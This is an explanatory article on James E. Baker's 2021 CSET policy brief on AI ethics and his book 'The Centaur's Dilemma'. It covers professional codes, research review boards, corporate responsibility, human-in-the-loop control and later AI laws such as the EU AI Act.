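# James E. Baker's "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence: A Policymaker's Introduction"

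## How the brief grew out of Baker's book

*Ethics and Artificial Intelligence: A Policymaker's Introduction* is a policy brief about what can guide artificial intelligence (AI) where law is missing or too rigid. James E. Baker, an American national security lawyer and former judge, wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center that studies the security effects of new technology. CSET published it in April 2021. Baker examines three tools: ethical principles and professional codes, the boards that review research at universities, and corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning duties a company accepts beyond what the law requires. He addresses his seventeen-page argument to officials, legislators and executives.

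Much of the brief comes from a longer work, *The Centaur's Dilemma: National Security Law for the Coming AI Revolution* (2020), which Baker published four months earlier. The same three tools fill one late chapter there. Knowing the book changes how one reads the brief, because in the book Baker treats ethics as the last part of a scheme he builds mostly from law.

Baker came to AI from government. His public service began with the Marine Corps, a Senate office and the State Department, according to his curriculum vitae at Syracuse University College of Law (2026). In 1994 he joined the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, and from 1997 to 2000 he was its legal adviser, working on intelligence, counterterrorism and military operations. He then spent fifteen years on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which reviews courts-martial,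 the last four as chief judge. His White House years seem to have influenced his AI work more than his years on the court, as much of that work concerns who makes decisions, on whose advice, and what record is kept.

Baker's AI work started in 2017 with a commission from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. He surveyed the law, norms and codes of conduct that bear on emerging technologies, chiefly AI, and produced a 250-page report. He did this during a year as a fellow at MIT, where he also researched the book. The MIT Center for International Studies described the study as unclassified in *Judge James E Baker joins CIS as a Robert E Wilhelm Fellow* (2017). In March 2018 he gave a talk at MIT titled "A Dangerous Nonchalance". *Artificial Intelligence, Law and National Security*, a chapter from Cambridge University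 Press, credits the talk in a footnote with starting its author's interest in AI.

Later in 2018 Baker moved to Syracuse University, where he directs the Institute for Security Policy and Law. He was a distinguished fellow at CSET from 2019 to 2022, and in 2019 CSET gave the Syracuse institute a two-year grant for research on AI and national security law, ethics and policy. The book and the brief both came out of that grant. So did a companion report by Baker on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, and a paper by his colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt on verifying AI arms control.

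### The centaur's dilemma

The book's title comes from the Defense Department's "centaur model", in which a machine supplies speed and capacity and a person supplies judgment, strategy and intuition. Baker explains in the book's introduction that AI can track targets, plan logistics and link data faster than any person can. Commanders may lose that advantage if they slow it down so that someone can check each step, but if they let it run, they may not understand or control what follows. The centaur's dilemma is his name for the problem of getting AI's benefits for national security "without losing control of the consequences".

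Officials usually discuss this in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve the machine's action, for example by deciding to fire. A person on the loop supervises and can override the weapon after it starts firing. A person out of the loop has no part in the action, which is roughly the position of someone who has launched a heat-seeking missile that has no abort switch. Baker reports that the secretary of defense said in 2016 that the department would not use AI-enabled weapons without someone in or on the loop, at least until another state did so. That is a large exception because it lets a rival's choice set the American standard.

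The dilemma has no general answer, and Baker does not offer one. He returned to it with two cases in *Promise and Peril*, a 2025 article for the Dakota Digital Academy. Software that defends a network against intrusion works only if it can act immediately and on its own. No sensible person would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, although time would be short there too. Urgency alone therefore cannot determine how much to delegate. For each use, one has to ask what the machine does better, what people do better, and what people do better with a machine's help. Mittelsteadt, in *Human-Machine Teaming*, goes further and finds some variant of the dilemma in nearly every legal and policy question about AI.

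What can law do about a problem that changes with each use? Baker gives national security law three purposes:

1. Law grants the authority to act and marks the limits of that authority.
2. Law provides a process for deciding.
3. Law upholds legal values, many of which he regards as security values as well.

With a facial recognition system, for instance, authority concerns whether an agency may collect the images, and process concerns who can approve a search and what record it leaves. A question of values arises when the system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

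Process is the most important of the three to his argument. He writes that legislation and case law always trail technology, so a statute that dictates a result, or regulates a particular technology as it stands today, will soon stop serving its purpose. He prefers laws that require good process and procedural checkpoints, so that an accountable person must decide before the government takes on a risk. Such laws can stay in force as the technology changes.

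Process takes time, which is a difficulty because the centaur's dilemma is itself about time. Baker responds by proposing what he calls a different kind of Turing test, which would test whether the government, not a computer, can build procedures that run at machine speed when they must and at human speed when that is wiser. In *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI* (2022), a review of the book, Steve Bunnell highlights the comparison with nuclear command. Leaders facing a nuclear attack may have a few minutes, whereas duelling algorithms may leave nanoseconds, so officials have to agree beforehand on what they will delegate to people and what they will write into code. Bunnell also reports Baker's warning that without an agreed doctrine nobody will know what to code. Baker presents meeting this demanding standard as work still to do.

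### From chapter 10 to the brief

The second half of the book asks how, if at all, the United States should regulate AI's national security uses. After a chapter on the three purposes, Baker takes up constitutional law, then existing statutes, then arms control, then the law of armed conflict. Only in chapter 10, "Completing the Template", does he reach professional codes, research review boards and CSR. The book's table of contents gives that chapter 29 pages out of nearly 300. His reason for including it is that law, though binding, democratic and national in scope, is hard to pass and often ends in a lowest-common-denominator compromise. (He makes the same complaint about ethics codes in the brief, so neither law nor ethics comes out as the reliable partner.)

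In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker relies more on law and less on ethics than someone who reads only the brief could conclude. Where no law clearly covers AI, he expects the government and its opponents to fight in court over the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and he expects officials to stretch old statutes to cover new missions. Unless policymakers make deliberate choices, and write them into law where necessary, he predicts piecemeal policy made through lawsuits and in moments of crisis. New Books Network, introducing an interview about the book, sums it up as a case for regulating AI through legislation. That summary is a little too simple given chapter 10, but it reflects the book's balance better than the brief alone does.

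The brief also leaves out nearly all of the book's analogies. In the book, Baker asks whether the legal review that new weapons undergo and the doctrine that holds commanders responsible for their forces could apply to security uses of AI in general. He also retells the grassroots campaign that led to the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines, to warn against assuming that Washington must lead the debate. The law of armed conflict appears in the brief only as an example of how general principles can govern unforeseen cases that no rule covers.

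The brief's most surprising omission is the dilemma in the book's title, which is named only in the author's note, as part of that title. Baker still proposes in the brief that researchers declare which people will be "in, on, or out of the loop", and he singles out work that removes people from active control as high-risk. But he does not explain the terms or say why control is hard to keep, so a newcomer has to get that from the book.

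On October 29, 2020, about a month before the book came out, CSET and the Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law held an online symposium for more than 180 people. The institute's report on it, *National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution* (2021), collects the speakers' observations, which were not meant to represent a consensus. It includes a call for lawyers to move beyond "bromides" about humans in the loop and AI principles, and to apply the principles to particular systems. Baker repeats that call in the brief.

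Some speakers were less worried about gaps in the law than Baker is. One said the law of armed conflict has no gaps "at the highest level", only lower down, in how to develop, field and operate teams of people and machines. Another cited a military safety standard for software whose failure could kill, which requires the government to present technical evidence that the chance of such a failure is below one in ten million. These are fair objections to the brief's opening claim that existing laws leave "huge gaps". They are weaker objections to the rest of the brief, which is mainly about universities and companies, where most AI research happens and where a Pentagon safety standard generally doesn't apply.

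### Law, policy and ethics

The brief is based on the idea that law compels, policy encourages and ethics guide. Law also applies across different groups and gives legislators a way to settle conflicts between values. But it leaves gaps where the federal government has no connection to an activity or no interest in it, or where the political will to legislate is lacking. It can also be too rigid for a field that needs room to innovate. Ethics can fill the gaps that law leaves, though Baker concedes that following them is voluntary.

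Two of the three tools meant to work where law does not reach get part of their force from law. State licensing makes lawyers' professional rules binding on them, and federal rules require review boards for government-funded research on human subjects. This does not refute the argument, but it means the tools will be strongest where some law already supports them.

Another problem came up at the symposium, which Baker leaves out of the brief. The US military, as a matter of policy, sometimes takes more care to spare civilians than the law of armed conflict demands. Outside groups may then argue that the law itself now requires the higher standard. Speakers agreed that this gives a government a reason not to set itself high standards. The suggested remedy was for officials to say plainly when they are following law and when they are following policy or ethics. The problem matters for anyone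 who wants voluntary standards to fill gaps in the law, because an agency will be slower to adopt a standard if it expects that standard to become binding.

Baker puts his advice at the front of the brief, as a list of considerations for policymakers. In short form they are:

1. Write "indicative actions" into ethics codes, meaning concrete examples of what complying with a principle requires.
2. Use review boards and CSR to fill the gaps between law and professional ethics.
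3. Treat the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a civil society document of 2018, as a checklist for legislation.
4. Decide whether AI research should go before review boards, and whether high-risk work should carry a burden of proof.
5. Have corporations set up a process for deciding their national security policies, with a voice for employees and consumers.
6. Keep government and industry talking about four sore points: uniformity in response, business with China and Russia, encryption, and privacy.
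7. Move from generic principles to specific applications.

In the April 2021 text, Baker announces "six" considerations but lists these seven. He may have added one late, and if so, it was plausibly the last, since that is the one that echoes the symposium. CSET later replaced the original file with a notice directing readers to an updated report, and its web page for the brief now lists the same seven items without a total.

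### Reception

Reviewers liked *The Centaur's Dilemma*, and they were largely the people Baker wrote it for. Bunnell, a former general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, called it a practical reference that officials should keep at hand. W. Renn Gade, who reviewed it for the security news site The Cipher Brief as general counsel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave it four trench coats out of four. Timothy Litka, an Army lawyer who reviewed it for an Air Force legal publication, also recommended it but noted that it raises "a lot more questions than it answers". Baker himself offers the book's ideas as a point of departure.

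The book's three reviewers paid the least attention to chapter 10, the basis for the brief. Bunnell mentions the three tools in half a sentence, and Gade skips them to discuss the statutes and treaties. Litka focuses on the chapter's point about lawyers. Baker says there that lawyers who cannot discuss AI will be left out when officials make decisions, or brought in only when a system is ready for use and the important choices have been made. The brief includes little of this beyond a remark that the professional duty of competence needs to be spelled out for AI. None of the reviewers asks whether codes, review boards or CSR have changed what anyone builds.

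The brief has drawn little published comment. Baker developed its last point further in a September 2021 lecture at George Washington University, titled "Beyond Principles".

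## Ethical principles and professional codes, and why Baker finds them insufficient

Baker's first tool covers a mixed set of documents. Some come from government, some from professional bodies, and some from conferences and campaigns. The one he most wants legislators to use is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He discusses eight documents at any length:

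| Document | Issuer | What it asks | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence (2020) | Defense Department, on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board | AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | Department policy |
| Principles of AI Ethics for the Intelligence Community (2020) | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Six principles: lawfulness and integrity, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centered use, security and resilience, sound science | Policy for the intelligence agencies |
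| Code of Ethics for Engineers | National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) | Put public safety, health and welfare first; act honorably and lawfully | A commitment by members |
| Code of Ethics | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Put public safety first, disclose dangers promptly, help the public understand new technology | A commitment by members |
| Ethically Aligned Design (2016) | IEEE | Raises questions about AI in eight areas, including transparency and accountability | No enforcement |
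| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | A conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 23 principles on research, values and long-term risks | Voluntary |
| Universal Guidelines (2018) | The Public Voice coalition | Twelve rights, duties and prohibitions | No legal force |
| Model Rules of Professional Conduct | American Bar Association (ABA) | Be competent and diligent; protect clients' information | Binding where states adopt parallel rules, but not written for AI |

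The principles have some specific content that their short labels don't show. "Governable", for instance, means that people can detect unintended behavior in a system and switch it off. Two of the Asilomar principles are that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, and that nations should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Baker quotes neither, which is odd in a brief on national security.

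Baker surveys documents and doesn't discuss moral theory, such as whether to judge an AI system by its consequences, by the duties of its makers or by their character. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) connects the two subjects by treating professional codes as a branch of virtue ethics, which starts from a person's moral character. Baker's own model is the law of armed conflict. The comparison slightly overstates the authority of the AI documents, because that law's principles, such as necessity and proportionality, are binding.

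### The case for codes, and how fast they change

Baker gives several reasons to take these documents seriously besides their use in filling gaps in the law. Professional bodies can amend a code faster, and with more certainty, than Congress can pass a statute. Debates inside IEEE and the ABA give legislators early notice of problems they will have to address. Ethics may also be what distinguishes democratic from authoritarian uses of AI, a point he takes from the Defense Innovation Board and a national commission on AI. He expects this distinction to have practical benefits, because engineers will be more willing to work for a government they trust, and allies more willing to cooperate with it. Most professional codes also require members to report violations, including safety concerns, although he asks whether institutions offer channels that "people will actually use".

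The claim about speed is the easiest to check, and the record is poor. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, updated its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992, according to McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

In April 2021, Baker wrote that it was time to tell lawyers what "diligent", "competent" and "reasonable" mean where AI is concerned. The ABA's ethics committee did so for generative AI tools in Formal Opinion 512, issued on July 29, 2024. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in the same month as Baker's brief, and the Act entered into force three days after the ABA opinion. The ABA therefore took about as long to interpret its existing rules as the European Union took to write and pass a long statute. Baker, however, was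 comparing the professions with Congress, which has passed nothing comparable.

The opinion is specific in the way Baker wanted. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the hours they actually work, however much time the tool saves them. They also have to check the tool's output. The opinion is advisory, and enforcement stays with the states. The California and Florida bars had already published their own guidance. The opinion mostly concerns lawyers' own use of AI, so it helps less with Baker's other question of how to advise clients about theirs.

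### Codes against incentives

Baker recommends the codes but raises four objections to relying on them. The first is that most are not binding, and a voluntary code is weak against professional incentives. He compares the phrase "strive to comply" in the IEEE code to a UN resolution that "calls on" states to take "appropriate" action. He suggests asking an engineering professor at MIT which is stronger, the IEEE code or the wish to be first to a patent or publication. He adds that blame does not always fall on the people responsible, since programmers may create a security flaw that security officers have to answer for.

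Survey evidence also supports this view, though the numbers are small. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 developers who put release deadlines first said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups reported significantly more interference than developers who put quality first.

McNamara and colleagues tested whether professional codes change decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from real disputes on a programmers' forum. The topics included collecting user data, reporting a problem and taking code home. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

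The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants (29 students and 49 professionals) to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group also saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

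The code had less effect here than Baker's objection would suggest. He blames competing incentives, but participants answering a questionnaire had no patents or promotions at stake, and those shown the code still answered much like the comparison group. However, with this sample the study could have missed a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general appeal. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

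In a later trial, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) showed a multimedia version of the ACM code to a randomly chosen subset of 225 IT students and professionals. They also found no measurable change in how participants answered ethical dilemmas. They describe their intervention as passive and suggest that more active training might do better. Both experiments tested brief exposure to a code with no penalty attached, so they provide little evidence about enforceable rules, such as those that can lead to a lawyer losing her license.

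A more encouraging finding from the 2018 study came from a dilemma about software that evades a test. It was modeled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an inspection. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to build the software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who did may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a memorable case might influence decisions when a general principle doesn't, which fits Baker's request that codes include concrete examples. NSPE (2024), whose code Baker quotes, reported the study's main null result to its members.

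### Vague rules, low minimums and single professions

Baker's second complaint is that codes are too general to guide anyone. Under Asilomar principle 5, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Baker finds this closer to a warning than a rule, and it comes without examples. Broad wording can still cover plain misconduct, such as financial self-dealing, but it fails when two legitimate values conflict. *Codes of ethics for software development*, from the German research institute bidt, makes the same criticism. Wording can also leave gaps. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that Asilomar's privacy principle covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them.

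There is now some evidence of developers writing more specific rules for themselves. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, take instructions from configuration files that developers add to a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used language models, checked against human readers, to search 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They found statements related to Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 39.4% of the files. These statements were concrete; accountability, for example, mostly appeared as a requirement that the agent get a person's approval.

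Not all of this should be attributed to the principles, because Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, and some of those may be ordinary good engineering. The instructions mainly served the project's developers and maintainers and rarely mentioned society at large, and nobody has yet tested whether the agents obey them. More broadly, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) finds little data on how organizations apply AI principles, despite the many guidelines that governments and international bodies have issued.

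Third, Baker argues that where a code does bind a profession, its members will have agreed only on a minimum, which he calls "the basement of permitted conduct, not its ceiling". Concerns about bias, privacy and data transparency appear mostly in the voluntary documents. Taken with his first objection, this leaves policymakers with binding codes that require little and more demanding documents that nobody has to follow. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 partly addresses this problem by deriving specific duties about AI from general rules that states already enforce.

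His last objection is that a professional code represents one discipline, and perhaps only the members who join the association and help draft the code. Limited collaboration with other disciplines probably makes this worse. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), around 30% of respondents said they never work with experts from fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and only about 4% said they always do.

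Baker aims this criticism at the professions, but Blue and Hogan make a broader version of it against Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's conference was by invitation, and Blue and Hogan argue that such meetings let the people who build a technology set the terms for how others debate and regulate it. Including people from several disciplines does not solve that problem. The criticism applies less to the Universal Guidelines, because civil society groups wrote them from the point of view of people affected by AI decisions.

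### Principles as drafts of law

A defender of principles can accept most of this and reply that Baker, like the experimenters, judges principles by the wrong results. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) concedes that early guidelines had little effect on how people developed software, but credits them with building shared norms. These norms were modeled on the principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just, with explainability added for AI. On this view, the main readers of a principles document are the people who will later write the law.

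The best example, which Baker leaves out, is the set of non-binding AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention took those principles into account, according to LexBlog, and OECD's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. The EU also based its legal definition of an AI system on the OECD's, according to the law firm White & Case.

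Biology offers an older precedent for voluntary principles gaining force through public funding. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. A year later, the National Institutes of Health turned those rules into guidelines for the research it funded. Blue and Hogan, who recount this history critically, note that scientists valued the process partly because it kept stricter government regulation away.

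Most principles, however, never become law. The OECD has recorded more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, and the vast majority are non-binding, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank.

### The Universal Guidelines as a checklist

To improve those odds, Baker proposes that legislators go through the twelve Universal Guidelines and decide whether to put each one into law, leave it to ethics or corporate policy, or drop it. Even if they disagree with the list, this would make every omission deliberate.

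More than 150 experts and 40 organizations had endorsed the guidelines by their launch in Brussels in October 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018), an announcement from EPIC, an American privacy group.

The checklist's wording in Baker's April 2021 brief matches a draft by The Public Voice from two weeks before the final version, so the final text is the better one to use. The draft's accountability guideline only requires institutions to be responsible for decisions made by an AI system. The final version adds that they should deploy a system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks. This addition is close to what Baker recommends, but a legislator who relied on his quotation would miss it.

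Three of the guidelines show how the exercise works when set against the EU AI Act:

- **Scoring.** The guidelines forbid national governments to keep a general-purpose score on their residents. The Act's ban on social scoring also covers companies, but applies only where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting.
- **Human decisions.** The guidelines give everyone a right to a final determination by a person. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is weaker. The Public Voice's explanatory memorandum retreats some way too: a self-driving car cannot wait for a human decision, so a person should assess the outcome when the system fails.
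- **Termination.** The guidelines oblige an institution to shut down a system it can no longer control. The Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, which is a duty to provide the switch more than a duty to use it.

The European Act and the Universal Guidelines differ most on national security. The Act exempts AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. The Guidelines contain no such exemption, and one of them forbids any institution to maintain a secret profiling system, which, read literally, would outlaw a good deal of intelligence work. Baker does not quote that guideline or discuss the problem, but his method handles it reasonably well, since Congress would have to say openly which agencies it was exempting and why. If Congress copied the European Act, it would copy the exemption too, and the agencies Baker cares most about would again rely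 on their own principles.

### From checklist to menu

By 2025 Baker had better texts to draw on, and in his essay for the Dakota Digital Academy he tells legislators to treat three of them as an "à la carte menu" rather than spend time debating which regulatory model is best. The three are the EU Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor had vetoed. For each use of AI, legislators would ask whether a tool, prohibition or process from the menu would be wise. Only then would they choose how to impose it, whether by statute, executive order, tax or insurance incentives, or voluntary practice.

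The menu is more useful than the checklist because its items include specific ways to put them into practice. The Universal Guidelines call for accountability, whereas the EU Act specifies automatic logs, operator training and outside conformity assessments. Baker still gives ethical codes a role where law is missing, but he now looks to legal texts for the details.

All three texts have since been amended or replaced. The EU amended its Act in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those rules include the oversight and stop-button requirements. The amendment also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual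 abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. Items on Baker's menu do not have to be in force, and he included a vetoed bill from the start. But the revocation shows a risk in his list of methods, because a new president can cancel an executive order in a day.

California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for a full-shutdown capability and outside audits. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

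## How officials and review boards should judge a particular use

Even with better legal texts, someone must decide whether a particular agency should use a particular system. Baker's central demand is that policymakers not approve an AI application until they have deliberately worked out how each relevant principle applies to it in context. An agency that has adopted "equitable" as a principle, for example, still has to decide what that means for a given drone or database.

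The law of armed conflict, Baker's model, shows what judging a particular use involves. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Each airstrike has to be judged separately, because the answer depends on who is in the building. Military lawyers have had decades to work out what proportionality means through manuals, training and past cases. The defense and intelligence principles for AI were about a year old when Baker wrote, so an official who had to apply "equitable" had few earlier decisions to consult.

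Baker adds five principles of his own to the agencies' lists, mostly in the form of questions:

| Principle | What officials should settle before they approve a use |
|---|---|
| Agency | Can people determine who uses their image, voice or data, and how? |
| Privacy | Who collects and combines the data, for what purpose, for how long and with how much notice? Can anyone sell it or send it abroad? |
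| Accountability | Who may ask to use the application? What standards and review apply, and what record remains? |
| Accuracy | Who has validated the data and the system and dealt with any bias? Who keeps testing after deployment? |
| Equality | Does the system treat disadvantaged groups differently without an empirical need? Did the data come from people who did not know, or who had to accept take-it-or-leave-it terms? |

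On privacy, Baker also wants agencies to protect data according to its value to AI, which may be much higher than when they collected it. A file of old visa photographs, for example, becomes more sensitive once software can match faces. This is sensible but hard to apply, since officials would have to guess what future software could do.

The approval rule makes officials decide but does not ensure that they decide well, since they could write a paragraph under each heading and approve anything. Baker's safeguard is the indicative action. In his example, which concerns equality, a code might require developers to train facial recognition on a "meaningful cross-section" of gender and race-based data. That helps, but "meaningful" is about as vague as "equality." The requirement also regulates the training data rather than the system's later mistakes, which cause the harm.

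### An invented example: face matching at an airport

Suppose a border agency wants to screen 100,000 travellers against a watch list, and that 10 of them are on it. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The system finds nearly all 10, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

| | On the watch list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | about 10 | about 100 | about 110 |
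| No alert | about 0 | about 99,890 | about 99,890 |
| All travellers | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, yet about 10 out of every 11 alerts are false. The system rarely misidentifies a traveller, but it checks so many innocent travellers that false alerts outnumber real matches. An officer who has heard only the 99.9% figure will treat the person in front of her as a probable suspect, though the alert has about a 9% chance of being right.

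Baker's accuracy questions can reveal this, provided officials ask what share of alerts is correct as well as how often the system errs. They should also ask who gets the false alerts. If one tenth of travellers have a false-alert rate five times the average, they receive half of all false alerts. His accountability questions cover who can add a face to the list, what an officer may do after an alert, and what record remains if the officer was wrong.

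An indicative action that settled these questions might read:

> A named supervisor approves every addition to the watch list in writing. Before launch, a laboratory independent of the vendor tests the system on images from the airport's cameras. Officers do not detain or question anyone because of an alert until a trained examiner has compared the photographs, checked the traveller's identity details and recorded the result. Each month the program director reports the share of alerts that were correct and the false-alert rate for each major group. If any group's rate is more than twice the average, the director suspends the system until the laboratory retests it.

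At five minutes each, 110 checks would take an examiner about nine hours, so the agency can keep a person in the loop. The thresholds are debatable. A stricter match setting would reduce false alerts but might miss some of the 10, and neither "accuracy" nor "equality" determines how many misses are acceptable. A named official has to decide that in order to write the rule.

### Review before the research starts

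Baker also wants review earlier, when a system is still a research proposal, and draws on several existing arrangements. One is the Common Rule, which requires universities to submit federally funded research on human subjects to an institutional review board (IRB). The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a full board approves a study by majority vote, with at least one member present whose main concerns are not scientific.

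In 2021, the policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) covered 15 agents and toxins, such as anthrax, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful. It divided responsibility among funding agencies, universities and lead researchers. The 1986 biotechnology framework is broader and uses a patchwork of laws to divide oversight of foods, drugs, plants and animals among several federal agencies. Baker admires how long it has lasted but objects that it covers only listed items, an approach he thinks would be too static for AI.

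Universities can also go beyond what the government requires. Princeton, for example, has its own rules on who may fly small drones on campus and which types they may fly. Many universities require ethics training through the CITI Program, an online consortium with more than a million users, and Baker suggests the program could teach AI ethics too. But he concedes that without government funding or a reporting requirement, review generally depends on researchers coming forward.

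He then asks whether it is time for "a common rule for AI", which might require:

1. a counterintelligence plan;
2. a plan for managing data and protecting its integrity;
3. proof of algorithmic design before deployment;
4. a plan to reduce bias;
5. stated parameters and limits for the research;
6. a declaration of which specific people would be in, on or out of the loop.

This list is better on security and record-keeping than on ethics. None of the six items has a board weigh whether a project's benefits justify its risks, which is central to IRBs' work now. The third item is also hard to interpret, because developers can document how they built and trained a neural network but often cannot explain why it produces a particular output.

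For high-risk work, Baker suggests considering "a burden of proof, persuasion, or a precautionary principle". He has in mind AI connected to physical or cyber weapons or to warning systems, work that creates counterintelligence risks, and work that removes people from active control. He doesn't explain how the options differ, but the choice matters. For example, a critic of software that interprets missile-warning sensors would ordinarily have to show that it is likely to raise false alarms. If the burden were on the researchers, they would have to show that false alarms are unlikely, relying heavily on simulations because real attacks are so rare. A strict precautionary rule might stop the project altogether, even if its purpose was to make warnings more reliable.

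### What existing boards cannot consider

The easiest way to create a common rule for AI would be to send AI research to the boards universities already have. However, under the Common Rule's approval criteria, which HHS codifies at 45 CFR 46.111, those boards are not supposed to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's version contained the same sentence in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. Most of what worries Baker, including weapons, surveillance and loss of control, is a long-range effect in this sense. He does not mention the restriction, which is a serious omission because a common rule for AI would have to reverse it.

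There is a reasonable case for the restriction. IRB members have no special ability to predict how others will use a discovery, and a board could block almost any basic research by imagining a bad enough use. Anyone who wants boards to judge AI research by its possible uses has to explain how boards would avoid doing this.

HHS's text also excludes from "research" any authorized operational activity in support of intelligence, defense or homeland security, and each agency determines which of its activities qualify. The border agency in the example could therefore probably deploy its system without IRB review. The text also lets agency heads extend the rule to other research they fund and waive parts of it, so an agency might be able to create an AI version of the rule for its grantees without waiting for Congress. That version still wouldn't cover most frontier AI research, which companies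 fund themselves.

### Stanford's review and company boards

Stanford University created a separate board for the effects that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe its first year. A Stanford AI institute agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed the review. Applicants submit a statement of the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their research design will reduce them. (Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began asking for specific countermeasures.)

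After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two panelists from different fields read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and can ask researchers to respond or revise. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

The board reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for further work on all 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 seed grants, and eventually supported every project. One team, which was building AI to interpret satellite and aerial images, acknowledged that authoritarian states might use it for surveillance but argued that those states already had the data they needed. The panel replied that naming the danger was not enough and pressed the team on how to prevent misuse, which is close to what Baker wants from a board.

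Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 seed grants answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few participants had applied partly because of the review. The board also supported every project, so it hasn't shown that it could stop a dangerous one, although its organizers wanted it to coach researchers and treated rejection as a last resort. Stanford's institute kept the requirement in later grant rounds. A comparison with similar grants that had no such review would be better evidence than another survey of participants.

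Baker suggests that companies consider review boards, and Microsoft's research division set up an ethics review program in 2013. Bernstein and colleagues propose tying review to something company researchers need, such as interns or new positions. At a frontier AI lab, computing time would probably be a stronger incentive.

A harder problem is that the executives who want a company's product usually also control the board that reviews it. In 2022 most of the outside ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised against a trial of Taser-armed drones. Axon then announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

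### What replaced the DURC policy

In 2024, a broader policy replaced the federal policy that Baker described, and on July 20, 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced that one with its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The new policy drops the list of agents and covers research on any biological agent if the research could lead to one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could have significant negative consequences for society.

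The government will not fund work that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might meet the definition needs an institutional review, a risk mitigation plan and a recommendation from a single independent federal body. Lead researchers must attest in writing which category their proposal falls into. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations of no such risk. After a violation, a researcher or university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

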